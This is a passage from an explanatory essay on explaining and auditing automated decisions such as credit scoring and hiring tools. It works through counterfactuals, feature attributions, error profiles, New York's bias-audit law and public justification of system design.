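Here x is the applicant's actual inputs, x′ is the altered inputs, f(x′) is the model's score for them, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term is large when the score for the altered inputs is far from the target, and d measures how much the altered inputs differ from the actual ones. The computer starts with a modest λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas training adjusts them to fit a fixed set of records.

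Everything then depends on what counts as a small change, since nobody can compare a thousand euros with a missed payment directly. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over inputs of |change in the input| ÷ MAD of the input

To calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD) for income, the lender finds the median income among its applicants, works out how far each applicant's income is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. A change in income counts as small if applicants' incomes commonly differ by that much.

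Suppose the invented lender's applicants have a MAD of 8 thousand euros for income and 1 for missed payments. The refused applicant has an income of 28 thousand euros and three missed payments, and she needs another 0.12 points. If the computer can choose any number, the nearest solution is 1.8 missed payments, at a distance of 1.2, but missed payments come only in whole numbers. The computer can instead fix the missed payments at each whole number in turn and find the smallest change in income that brings the score to at least 0.6.

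| Missed payments | Income (euros) | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40,000 | 0.60 | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.60 | 2 ÷ 8 + 1 = 1.25 |
| 1 | 28,000 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 0 | 28,000 | 0.78 | 3 |

The nearest workable counterfactual changes both inputs a little. The lender would also have approved her with an income of 40,000 euros, or with one missed payment instead of three, and most people would find either of these single changes easier to understand. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals because the mathematically nearest one may not be the most useful.

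Oddly, this measure of distance makes the nearest answer depend partly on how much other people's incomes vary. If the MAD for income were 12 instead of 8, the income of 40,000 would be at a distance of 1 and would become the nearest answer, even with the same applicant and the same formula.

Wachter and colleagues ran into similar trouble in their experiments. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this model had 941 weights, too many to explain one by one. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. When they measured the changes with an ordinary squared distance, the results included races that were fractions or negative numbers. Restricting race to its two recorded values still produced a previous grade average of −1.6 for one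 student and 8.4 for another, although the students' real averages lay between 2.4 and 3.7. Dividing each variable's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD) produced sensible explanations, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

For the two black students in the group, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. Such a result can help someone contest a decision, because it shows that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule out that race affected the prediction, because it describes only one way to change the outcome.

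### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution takes another approach and gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. With the lender's formula, the calculation is to multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant and the average applicant, who earns 40,000 euros and has missed one payment:

income: 0.01 × (28 − 40) = −0.12

missed payments: −0.1 × (3 − 1) = −0.20

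The two numbers add up to −0.32, the full difference between her 0.48 and the average applicant's 0.8. Both facts counted against her, but the missed payments counted more.

These figures depend on what her income is compared with. Her income added 0.28 to her score when measured from zero, but took off 0.12 when measured from the average. Both statements are true, but the first makes her income sound like an advantage and the second makes it sound like a problem.

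The choice of comparison can change the main reason for a refusal. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the official commentary on American credit rules lets a lender compare a refused applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose that, on average, the people who only just passed earn 35,000 euros and have missed 2.5 payments. Compared with them, the applicant loses 0.07 for her income and 0.05 for her missed payments, so income becomes the main reason.

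More complicated models have no single weight for income, because the effect of a higher income may depend on everything else in the applicant's file. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how tools such as LIME get round this by building a simpler model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to the applicant's. The applicant then receives an attribution for the simpler model rather than the one that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues found that such local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even with only one variable.

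Attributions and counterfactuals serve the three aims unequally.

| Aim | Attribution: −0.12 for income, −0.20 for missed payments | Counterfactual: an income of 40,000, or one missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Shows which facts weighed most against her | Shows some of the facts that the outcome depended on |
| Contest | Suggests which entry to check first | Shows whether correcting an entry would reverse the refusal |
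| Change | Gives no target, since it leaves out the threshold | Gives a target, as long as the model stays the same |

The attribution and the counterfactual are most useful together when the applicant wants to contest the decision. The attribution leads her to check her payment record, where she finds the namesake's debts. If two of the three payments aren't hers, the counterfactual shows that she would have got the loan without the mistake. If only one isn't hers, her corrected score is 0.58 and the lender would still have refused her. She should still have the record corrected, but an appeal based on that mistake alone would fail.

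According to Barocas and colleagues, listing the main reasons for a decision respects the applicant's entitlement to know what counted against her. They connect counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have led to a different decision, with another idea of respect, which recognizes that she has plans of her own.

### Who chooses the advice, and whether anyone can follow it

The lender chooses which row in the table of counterfactuals to send the applicant, and any of them would be true. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing counterfactual tools produce one kind of sufficient reason. For example, having only one missed payment would have been sufficient for approval, but it wasn't necessary, because a higher income would also have worked. An applicant who receives only one counterfactual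 may easily think it describes the only way to get approved.

Barocas and colleagues worry about the power this gives to lenders. At best, the lender decides for the applicant which change would suit her, although the explanation is supposed to respect her autonomy. At worst, it picks whatever suits its own business. To choose well, the lender would need to know about her family, health and job prospects, so she would have to give up some privacy to get better advice. The lender could instead send her many counterfactuals and let her choose, but enough of them would reveal its model, and a lender that fears this is unlikely to send them.

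The advice may also be hard to follow, because a model's inputs don't always correspond to actions a person can take. To reach 40,000 euros, the applicant needs a pay rise of more than 40%. If the three missed payments are really hers, she can't undo them. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that looks at income and length of employment. If an applicant changes jobs to raise his income, his length of employment resets to zero, and he may be rejected again despite the higher salary. If he waits for a pay rise at his present firm, his length of employment also increases, so he needs a smaller rise than the letter stated.

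Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat the inputs as independent. They defend this partly by pointing to the aim of finding errors, and for that aim the defence is convincing. A clerk who enters the wrong income doesn't change the length of employment, so it makes sense to check one entry at a time. But an applicant who wants to change her circumstances needs to know how a new job would affect all her inputs at once, and the method doesn't show this. They reply that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to lay people, which is true, but she still lacks the information she needs.

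The best advice also depends on how long each change would take. Barocas and colleagues imagine a borrower who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the rise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait, but if he needs the money now and can change jobs at once, it is better to advise him to raise his income. The lender may also revise its model before an applicant has followed the advice. If it raised its threshold to 0.65, it would refuse the applicant again even if she reached 40,000 euros exactly as advised.

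Developers have tried to avoid impossible advice by restricting counterfactuals to things people can change. Górski gives the example of a bank whose model counts a borrower's age against him. He can't become younger, so the bank advises him to cancel some credit cards. The advice is practical, but it leaves out his age, the fact that would help him most if he wanted to contest the decision. A tool that filters out unchangeable facts will tend to filter out age, sex and ethnic origin, which are central to discrimination law. A lender that wants to give practical advice and also help people contest decisions therefore has to tell them about facts they can't change.

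### Correct explanations of unjustified decisions

Even if the lender avoids all these problems and its letter gives the applicant a correct attribution and a realistic counterfactual, she would have an explanation but not a justification, in Yeung and Weller's terms.

This gap is the main objection to technical explanation in several recent papers. Górski, who writes about credit scoring in the EU, argues that lenders should give applicants a justification, and calls the goal "justifiable AI". Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. A judge may arrive at a ruling through intuition or even prejudice, but has to defend it with facts and law. A record of the judge's brain activity would not justify the ruling, and Górski thinks technical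 explanations too often offer the equivalent of such a record.

On this view, the lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and show how the refusal follows from them. Citing the credit agency's score alone would not be enough, just as a Polish court, in Górski's comparison, could not rule simply by announcing that an expert had decided. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a regulatory fiction, because a firm can formally comply with a duty to explain and still give consumers nothing they can use.

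Górski is right that weights don't justify a decision, but goes too far in treating them as useless to the consumer. The applicant with the namesake's debts needs to know that the lender counted three missed payments, a technical fact that a well-argued defence of the lender's policy could easily omit. A justification written afterwards may also be persuasive but have little to do with what drove the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft such justifications from the case data and the output of technical tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Unless that safeguard worked very well, the lender would be sending out fluent reasons for refusals it had made on other grounds.

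*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that rights to explanation, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, reassure people but mislead them because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. If so, better letters won't help much. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, has a similar concern and would therefore avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the output. An opaque system could still support a high-stakes decision if someone can explain the decision itself.

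A loan officer would meet Buijsman's condition if she used the 0.48 as one piece of evidence and then gave her own reasons. A lender that refuses thousands of people automatically would have to hire many loan officers to meet it. Their reasons would also be open to the earlier doubts about human committees, so the lender would have to check them against its actual pattern of decisions.

### What people take from an explanation

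Górski rests part of the case on earlier studies, some of them co-authored by Górski, in which lawyers saw the output of common explanation tools. In one, the tools marked the fragments of a text that had mattered most to the program's classification, and the lawyers were unsure how to interpret these fragments. Tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike the reasoning they were used to. Lawyers are a revealing group to test because they read difficult documents for a living, but they were looking for legal arguments. A loan applicant who wants to know which of her debts the lender counted is asking for something simpler.

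Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied people closer to the applicant's position. Their 30 participants included users and people whom such systems affect. The researchers explained to them an Austrian algorithm that sorts job-seekers by their chances of finding work, using facts such as age, gender, citizenship and education. The Austrian employment agency had piloted it in 2018 but never put it into regular use. In the explanation, the algorithm puts an invented job-seeker called Hannah in the middle group, and an employee confirms the result.

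All the participants saw the same flowchart, but each received the details as written comments, in conversation with a researcher, or in an interactive version. They then did two tasks and gave a short interview. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding from educational theory. A person who understands something can explain it, interpret it, apply it, see it from other perspectives, empathise with views that seem strange, and reflect on their own assumptions. This is a more demanding test than asking people whether they found the explanation clear.

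After the explanation, participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, but the detail and quality of their reasoning varied with how well they had understood it. Schmude and colleagues also found that conversation engaged participants more and gave the researchers a better view of what participants had understood. That fits Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts, who, unlike the writer of a standard letter, can notice when an applicant has misunderstood something.

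The study can't show how much the explanations improved understanding, because every participant received one. With only 30 participants across three versions, it is too small to rank them with much confidence. The explanations were global, so the results may not apply to an attribution or a counterfactual for one refusal. Hannah's file contained no mistake for participants to find, and nobody had to act on advice and apply again. The study therefore gives some evidence about understanding a system, but almost none about whether an explanation would help the loan applicant get her record corrected or her next application approved.

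## Disclosure to auditors, regulators and courts

Auditors should check whether the lender treats everyone fairly, because they can examine thousands of decisions rather than one. A system is auditable if an independent expert can get enough access to test its owner's claims about it and work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Auditability is different from explanation. To test whether the lender's formula works equally well for men and women, an auditor needs past applications, their scores, and records of who repaid. She may also want to run invented applicants through the system. She doesn't need a plain-language reason for any single refusal. A lender could send every applicant an excellent explanation and still be impossible to audit if no outsider could compare the explanations with each other or with the lender's records.

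### What each kind of access allows

With query access, the auditor submits applications and sees the results but not the model. If the invented lender shows her the scores, she can recover the starting 0.5 and both weights with three well-chosen queries. She can also change an applicant's name to see whether the result changes. If the model has five hundred decision trees and uses two hundred facts about each applicant, she can still test particular suspicions, but she can't try every combination. She also can't learn from queries whether people who score 0.48 usually default. And she has to trust that the lender runs the same model for her as for its customers, although cryptographic proofs can help verify this.

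Internal access covers the model's weights, the code and the training data. The auditor can recalculate old scores, look for branches that affect only a few people, and check how the software company prepared its data. She might find that the company counted missed payments twice for people who had moved house. Cofone and Strandburg argue that auditors need the code, data and implementation details to check whether results are reproducible. But she can't learn from the code who chose a threshold of 0.6, or whether staff ever overrule the score.

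Auditors, regulators and courts need both documents and logs. Documents can show who set the threshold, what tests the developer ran, and what uses it intended. Logs record what the system received and returned. If an applicant's file contains the debts of someone with the same name, the logs might show that the credit agency sent the wrong number and the formula processed it correctly, while the contract shows who was responsible for checking it. Documents are weak evidence by themselves because the company wrote them. A firm may state that its hiring system takes fairness into account, but, as Cofone and Strandburg note, this doesn't reveal whether the training data favoured one group.

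### Why decision-makers may be bad judges of secrecy

The lender decides how much an auditor sees unless a law requires it to give access. Cofone and Strandburg think this is a mistake because they regard the lender as an agent of the public with interests of its own. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent knows more than the people it acts for and can use that advantage for itself.

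A private lender is harder to see as the public's agent than a government department is, and would probably say that it works for its shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg reply that laws on discrimination and consumer protection give private firms public duties when they decide about credit, jobs, housing or education, though they don't try to settle how far those duties extend. Their argument doesn't depend much on the word "agent", because it works as long as the lender has legal duties that cost money to meet and outsiders can't easily see whether it meets them.

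The lender's interests can affect the design of its system. The lender notices the money it loses when a borrower defaults, but the profit it loses by refusing someone who would have repaid never appears in its accounts. It therefore has more reason to prevent bad loans than wrong refusals, even though a wrongly refused applicant may lose the chance to start a business. Cofone and Strandburg see the same pattern in PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen. They report that 99.4% to 99.9% of its positive predictions were wrong, depending on the type of crime. Police departments complain when such a program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in whether the police buy it.

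The same interests affect what the lender discloses. It bears the cost of any complaints and lawsuits that follow disclosure, while other people get most of the benefit. A lender that has tested its system too little is more likely to defend secrecy by warning that applicants will game the system or competitors will copy it than by admitting the lack of testing. These warnings may sometimes be true.

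Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with information that is safe to disclose. Developers would calculate an error profile, the rates of each kind of wrong decision broken down by group. Deployers, such as lenders, would publish it along with the share of each group that they approve. If the profile looked bad, the lender would have to justify it. If the lender couldn't, a regulator or court could order fuller disclosure, in stages if necessary. If the lender had no error profile at all, policymakers might ban it from using the system.

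A system that rarely produces false positives or false negatives, for any group, gives little cause for suspicion. One that often produces both needs a justification, such as the high cost of doing better. In between, it matters which mistakes the system makes and who suffers from them. One kind of mistake can justifiably be more common than the other. For example, criminal courts should acquit more guilty people than they convict innocent ones, and it is better for a food stamp programme to pay a family that doesn't qualify than to turn away a hungry one. The lender therefore gets a chance to defend its error rates before it has to disclose more.

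### What an error profile reveals

Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people in each of two groups apply to the lender, and it wrongly refuses 50 in group A and 150 in group B. Creditworthy people in group B are then three times as likely to be refused (15% compared with 5%). The lender could truthfully advertise that it approves 90% of creditworthy applicants, which would hide the difference. Chance is a very unlikely explanation with this many people, though with only 20 in each group, a difference between one wrong refusal and three could easily be due to chance.

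The auditor can learn all this without seeing the formula. Nobody can work out the formula from this information, because countless formulas would produce the same 50 and 150. It therefore gives competitors nothing to copy and doesn't show applicants what to write on the form.

For the same reason, the error profile doesn't explain the difference. The credit agency may mix up files more often in group B because more people in that group share a surname, in which case the agency should correct its records. Missed payments may be a less reliable sign of default in group B because more people there have irregular wages and catch up later, in which case the software company should change the weights. Or many creditworthy people in group B may score just under 0.6, in which case the lender could lower the threshold and accept more defaults. The auditor needs the records and the model to find out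 which explanation is right.

She also needs to know about wrong approvals. Suppose another 500 applicants in each group would not repay, and the lender approves 125 of them in group A and 25 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy but refused | 50 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 125 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| All errors | 175 of 1,500 | 175 of 1,500 |
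| All approvals | 1,075 of 1,500 | 875 of 1,500 |

The lender makes the same number of mistakes about each group, but it mostly errs by giving loans to people in group A and by denying them to people in group B. Cofone and Strandburg call this "disparate asymmetry" and consider it a strong sign of a principal-agent problem. Their real-world example is COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

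The biggest practical difficulty is knowing that the 150 people in group B would have repaid, because the lender normally sees repayments only from people it approved. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, looking back at earlier decisions, or using the training or test data. But a lender's own data may have the same gap, since it is mostly about past borrowers. The lender could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of people it would usually refuse, but some of them would default.

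Cofone and Strandburg answer that a decision-maker who can't produce an error profile for an important system has failed a minimum standard, and that regulators can still compare approval rates. That is a fair response to a lender that never tried to measure its errors, but it is harsher on one that tried and couldn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Approval rates are also a poor substitute for an error profile, because they don't distinguish applicants who were wrongly refused from those who were rightly refused.

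### When applicants could game the system

Cofone and Strandburg had already argued in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game these systems only in a narrow range of situations, where four conditions hold at once. The system must measure what it is meant to measure loosely enough to leave room for gaming. The disclosure must concern something applicants can change. The change must be worth making for them. And it must improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

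An applicant's age fails the second condition. Paying her bills on time usually fails the last one, as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* points out.

But sometimes an applicant can change an input without changing the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose the lender adds 0.15 to the score of anyone with a savings account, because savers have tended to repay. The refused applicant can open an empty account and raise her score from 0.48 to 0.63, which now qualifies her, although she is no thriftier than before. If enough people do this, having an account will stop predicting repayment.

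The lender could instead use the average balance over two years, which is hard to raise without saving. Cofone and Strandburg make a similar suggestion about a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Ten hours of volunteering is easy to fake, but hardly anyone would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job. But a better measure can reduce applicants' privacy, since the lender would need two years of bank records instead of a yes or no.

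The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes how, once people began to understand credit scoring, an industry grew up to raise their scores even when their creditworthiness hadn't improved. It argues that people can adapt faster than an institution can adjust its algorithm. This kind of gaming is a good reason not to publish every weight, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best one available. But it is a much weaker reason to refuse an audit, because the auditor isn't the one being scored. It also gives a lender no reason to hide its error profile or the sources of its training data, since applicants can't manipulate either.

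A regulator can also use the error profile to judge whether the lender's fear of gaming is sincere. Successful gaming produces wrong approvals, so Cofone and Strandburg would be suspicious of a lender that cites gaming as its reason for secrecy when it already makes many wrong approvals and few wrong refusals. This pattern isn't conclusive, since a lender might tolerate its present losses but be unable to afford larger ones.

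### Trade secrets and restricted audiences

The main argument for trade secrecy is Weller's worry that copying discourages investment. In most industries this protection is temporary, because competitors can buy the product and take it apart, or invent it themselves. These methods work badly for credit scoring, because each applicant sees only their own result and only the lender knows which borrowers repaid. A lender's scoring method may therefore stay secret much longer than the lender needs to recover its investment.

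Cofone and Strandburg find the argument for secrecy weakest when a government develops a system itself or pays a company to design one, since the developer has already been paid, and strongest when a company sells an accurate product on the open market. An inaccurate product contains little worth protecting. Secrecy may even reward the wrong companies, because buyers often can't tell how good a decision-making system is, even after using it.

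A developer with an accurate commercial product can reasonably keep its details from competitors, but not from everyone. An independent auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, and a government agency can inspect the system without publishing what it finds. In a lawsuit, a court can restrict the details to the other side's lawyers and experts, or a judge can examine them privately.

These intermediaries can have interests of their own. An auditor paid by the lender may want to be hired again, and an agency may grow too close to the industry it supervises. Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to how auditors are funded. Intermediaries may also need expertise in both lending and machine learning, which few people have.

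### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to ensure that any automated hiring or promotion tool they use has had a bias audit, and to notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online. The department can seek fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

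The audits compare selection rates by sex and race rather than error rates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

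Selection rates can hide a serious disparity. In the lending example, the approval rates are 72% for group A and 58% for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.81. The lender would satisfy the four-fifths rule while wrongly refusing three times as many creditworthy people in group B as in group A.

The law also doesn't settle how auditors should get access to a system, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. Without that access, the auditor may be able to calculate an impact ratio but not explain it.

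Wright and colleagues also measured how often employers published audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices.

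The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, since it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent to applicants later.

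Employers have a reason not to publish bad audit results, because the results could help someone sue them for discrimination. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers hiding their worst results but doesn't prove that they did.

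Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

The data behind the ratios had serious problems. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random. The law also lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a report may reveal little about the employer that posted it.

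Many applicants also did not give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 men and 100 women, another 20 people applied without giving their sex, and all 20 were women. If the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.67. If it advanced them, it advanced 60 of 120, and the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%.

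These results only partly test Cofone and Strandburg's proposal. New York requires disclosure of the selection rates they would use as a fallback, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof as they propose. An employer that reports a low ratio doesn't have to justify it or disclose anything more, and if an employer publishes nothing, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law applies to it.

The city has also struggled to enforce existing duties. The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to a vendor's article, *NYC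 Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The article also reports that the department received only two complaints in two years.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obeyed the law. The Comptroller noted in an announcement, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often don't know an automated tool has screened them. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but an employer that failed to notify applicants also made them less likely to complain.

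DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve its enforcement, although DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires and so benefits from stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained funding and staff under a new commissioner. That warning concerns the department's work in general, and even if enforcement of Local Law 144 became stricter, employers could still report a low impact ratio and keep using the tool.

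## Disclosure to the public

Disclosure to the public means telling citizens that a system exists, what goal it serves and why its owner chose that goal, so that the owner can justify its use to them. Most of these citizens will never apply for a job or loan that the system helps decide, so they have no decision to contest, but they may still object to living in a society that makes decisions this way. New York requires employers to publish how often their hiring tools select men and women, but not what they want the tools to achieve or why hiring should work that way.

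### Reasons that everyone could accept

It isn't obvious whose standards a justification has to meet. A lender might defend its formula on the grounds that it predicted past defaults well, and an applicant might answer that it is wrong to judge her by what other borrowers did. If the lender's standards decide, it will always approve its own system, but if the applicant's do, one person with unusual views could veto even an accurate and carefully tested system.

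Political philosophers have the same problem with laws, and one answer is public reason. Laws bind everyone, so on this view they need a justification that every reasonable person could accept, whatever their religion or politics. Equality of opportunity could justify a law, but Catholic doctrine could not, even if true, because atheists can reasonably reject it. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) quotes Binns, who applies this requirement to automated decisions. The lender would have to defend its system on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, including the applicants it refuses.

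The requirement covers facts as well as values. Suppose an insurer charges women less because they have fewer car accidents than men. Being a woman doesn't itself make anyone drive carefully, so the insurer is relying on a correlation and has to show that this is an acceptable basis for different prices. Public reason also limits what people can complain about. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion and a new scoring system does not, those tenants will find it harder to get a flat, but they can't object on grounds that everyone else could accept.

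Legislators can't foresee every system, and a lender may not notice that it is breaking discrimination law until it has to write down its goals and the limits on them. This is a good reason to make the lender write them down, but a weaker reason to let the public judge them again, since the lender might reply that it already obeys the law, which a democratic legislature has debated and passed.

Public reason is also more useful for ruling out bad reasons than for choosing between good ones. Avoiding losses and giving more people access to credit are both respectable aims, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. Philosophers disagree about how far the requirement of public reason extends beyond the state to private firms. Even where it clearly applies, the public can't judge the lender's reasons without knowing what the lender has built and why.

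### Publishing the design

Loi and colleagues propose "design publicity", under which the owner of an automated system would publish its goal, the measurable target that stands in for the goal, and evidence of how well the system meets the target. The owner would also have to show that the same rules apply to everyone. Loi and colleagues compare this to explaining a chair's four legs and flat seat by saying that the designer wanted it to be stable and comfortable, rather than by describing how the wood bears the load.

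They think explanations of single decisions leave out whether the criteria are justified. A letter may tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had missed only one payment, but not why lenders should count missed payments. Such letters can also mislead people about discrimination. A model may disadvantage a racial group by using postcodes, and the explanation would then never mention race. A letter telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she were of another race seems to show discrimination, but the developer may have included race to make error rates equal across groups.

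The main example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor has to turn "security without too much disruption" into something a computer can maximise, perhaps by counting every mistake equally. Letting in a terrorist would then count the same as turning away an innocent fan. Security experts would probably object, but they could do so only if the vendor had published this choice.

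The invented lender's choices are less dramatic, but people could argue about them in the same way.

| Part | What the lender might publish | What a critic might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Value | We want to profit by lending to people who will repay, and to treat all groups fairly | Whether profit should decide who gets credit |
| Translation | "Repay" means never being more than 90 days late; "fairly" means the same overall error rate in every group | Whether people who pay late but in full are bad borrowers |
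| Performance | We make mistakes about 12% of applicants in group A and 12% in group B | How the lender knows that the people it refused would have repaid |
| Consistency | An outside check found that every applicant faced the same formula and threshold, and we announce all changes | Whether staff make exceptions that the records don't show |

The translation deserves the most attention because a lender can hide a lot in it. The performance figures come from the earlier example of two groups, where the lender perfectly meets its own definition of fairness. But it refuses creditworthy people in group B three times as often as those in group A, so it would fail badly if fairness meant refusing them at equal rates. A lender could truthfully publish only "we tested our system for fairness and it passed" and leave out this difference. Loi and colleagues want the lender to declare which definition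 it used and, if possible, defend the choice, since a system often can't satisfy all the definitions.

The threshold also depends on a value judgement. Suppose the lender earns 1,000 euros when a borrower repays and loses 5,000 when one defaults. It breaks even if five borrowers in six repay, so it should refuse any group of applicants expected to repay less often than that. Now suppose it also counts 1,500 euros of harm to each creditworthy person it turns away. A wrong refusal then costs 2,500 euros, and lending is worthwhile as long as at least two borrowers in three repay. Data can help to estimate these amounts, but can't settle whether the lender should count the harm to applicants it wrongly refuses.

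Loi and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions. They argue that if the design is justified and the lender applies it consistently, all its decisions are justified, including the wrong ones. Nobody can predict repayment perfectly, partly because it depends on what borrowers freely choose to do. Making an exception for one applicant would be unfair to the others. In their example, a hospital allocates scarce treatment by lottery, but someone quietly skips the lottery when the head physician's son needs treatment.

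This works for an applicant who missed three payments but would still have repaid the loan. It doesn't work for one whose file contains a namesake's debts. The lender treated her consistently by applying its usual formula to the number in her file, but the number was wrong and somebody could easily have corrected it. Design publicity therefore can't replace the explanation she needs, and Loi and colleagues don't claim that it serves every purpose of explanation.

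### Seeing a system without controlling it

Critics doubt that public disclosure achieves much. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford argue that people too easily assume that seeing a system means understanding it, and that understanding it means being able to govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency, some concerning knowledge and others power.

Ananny and Crawford use Google's photo software, which labelled black people as gorillas, to show that being able to inspect a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Google's engineers could inspect everything and still couldn't say precisely where the fault was. Publishing the code would have helped outsiders even less. Code and data also show a system at only one moment, and many systems change as they receive new data. Because a system's effects also depend on people and institutions, Ananny and Crawford recommend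 looking across a system as well as inside it. For example, inspecting the invented lender's formula would not reveal that the credit agency mixes up files.

They observe that disclosure often works by shaming people, so it may not work on organisations that don't mind being shamed. Companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood demands for openness. If abuses continue after they become public, people may become more cynical. An organisation can also bury the important facts by releasing too much, for example by printing hundreds of reams of records for its critics to search by hand. Disclosure can also hurt people with good reasons to hide, such as members of a persecuted group.

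The objections about knowledge apply more strongly to publishing code than to design publicity. Citizens can find out that a lender aims for equal overall error rates, and whether it achieves them, even if nobody understands its five hundred decision trees. The requirement to announce changes partly solves the problem of snapshots. Loi and colleagues would also require the owner of a high-stakes system to justify retraining it by showing that performance improves considerably.

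The point about power is harder to answer, because a lender could publish everything in the table, listen to the criticism and carry on. Voters can at least remove a government that does this. Ananny and Crawford treat each limit of openness as a sign of what else accountability requires, not as a reason to give up on openness. If shaming doesn't work, reformers should address the imbalance of power that makes it fail. If even people with full access can't explain a system's failures, perhaps nobody should build it.

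Murray-Rust and colleagues, writing in 2025 about AI in public services, address the problem of power by calling transparency meaningful only if it gives people some possibility of acting. The Mechanical Turk tool is a good example because it informed workers and put them in touch with one another, so they could press for better jobs together. By this standard, the lender's page should also explain who can change the threshold, when they will next review it and how to put a case to them. Adding this takes little work, but it helps only if the people named have to respond.

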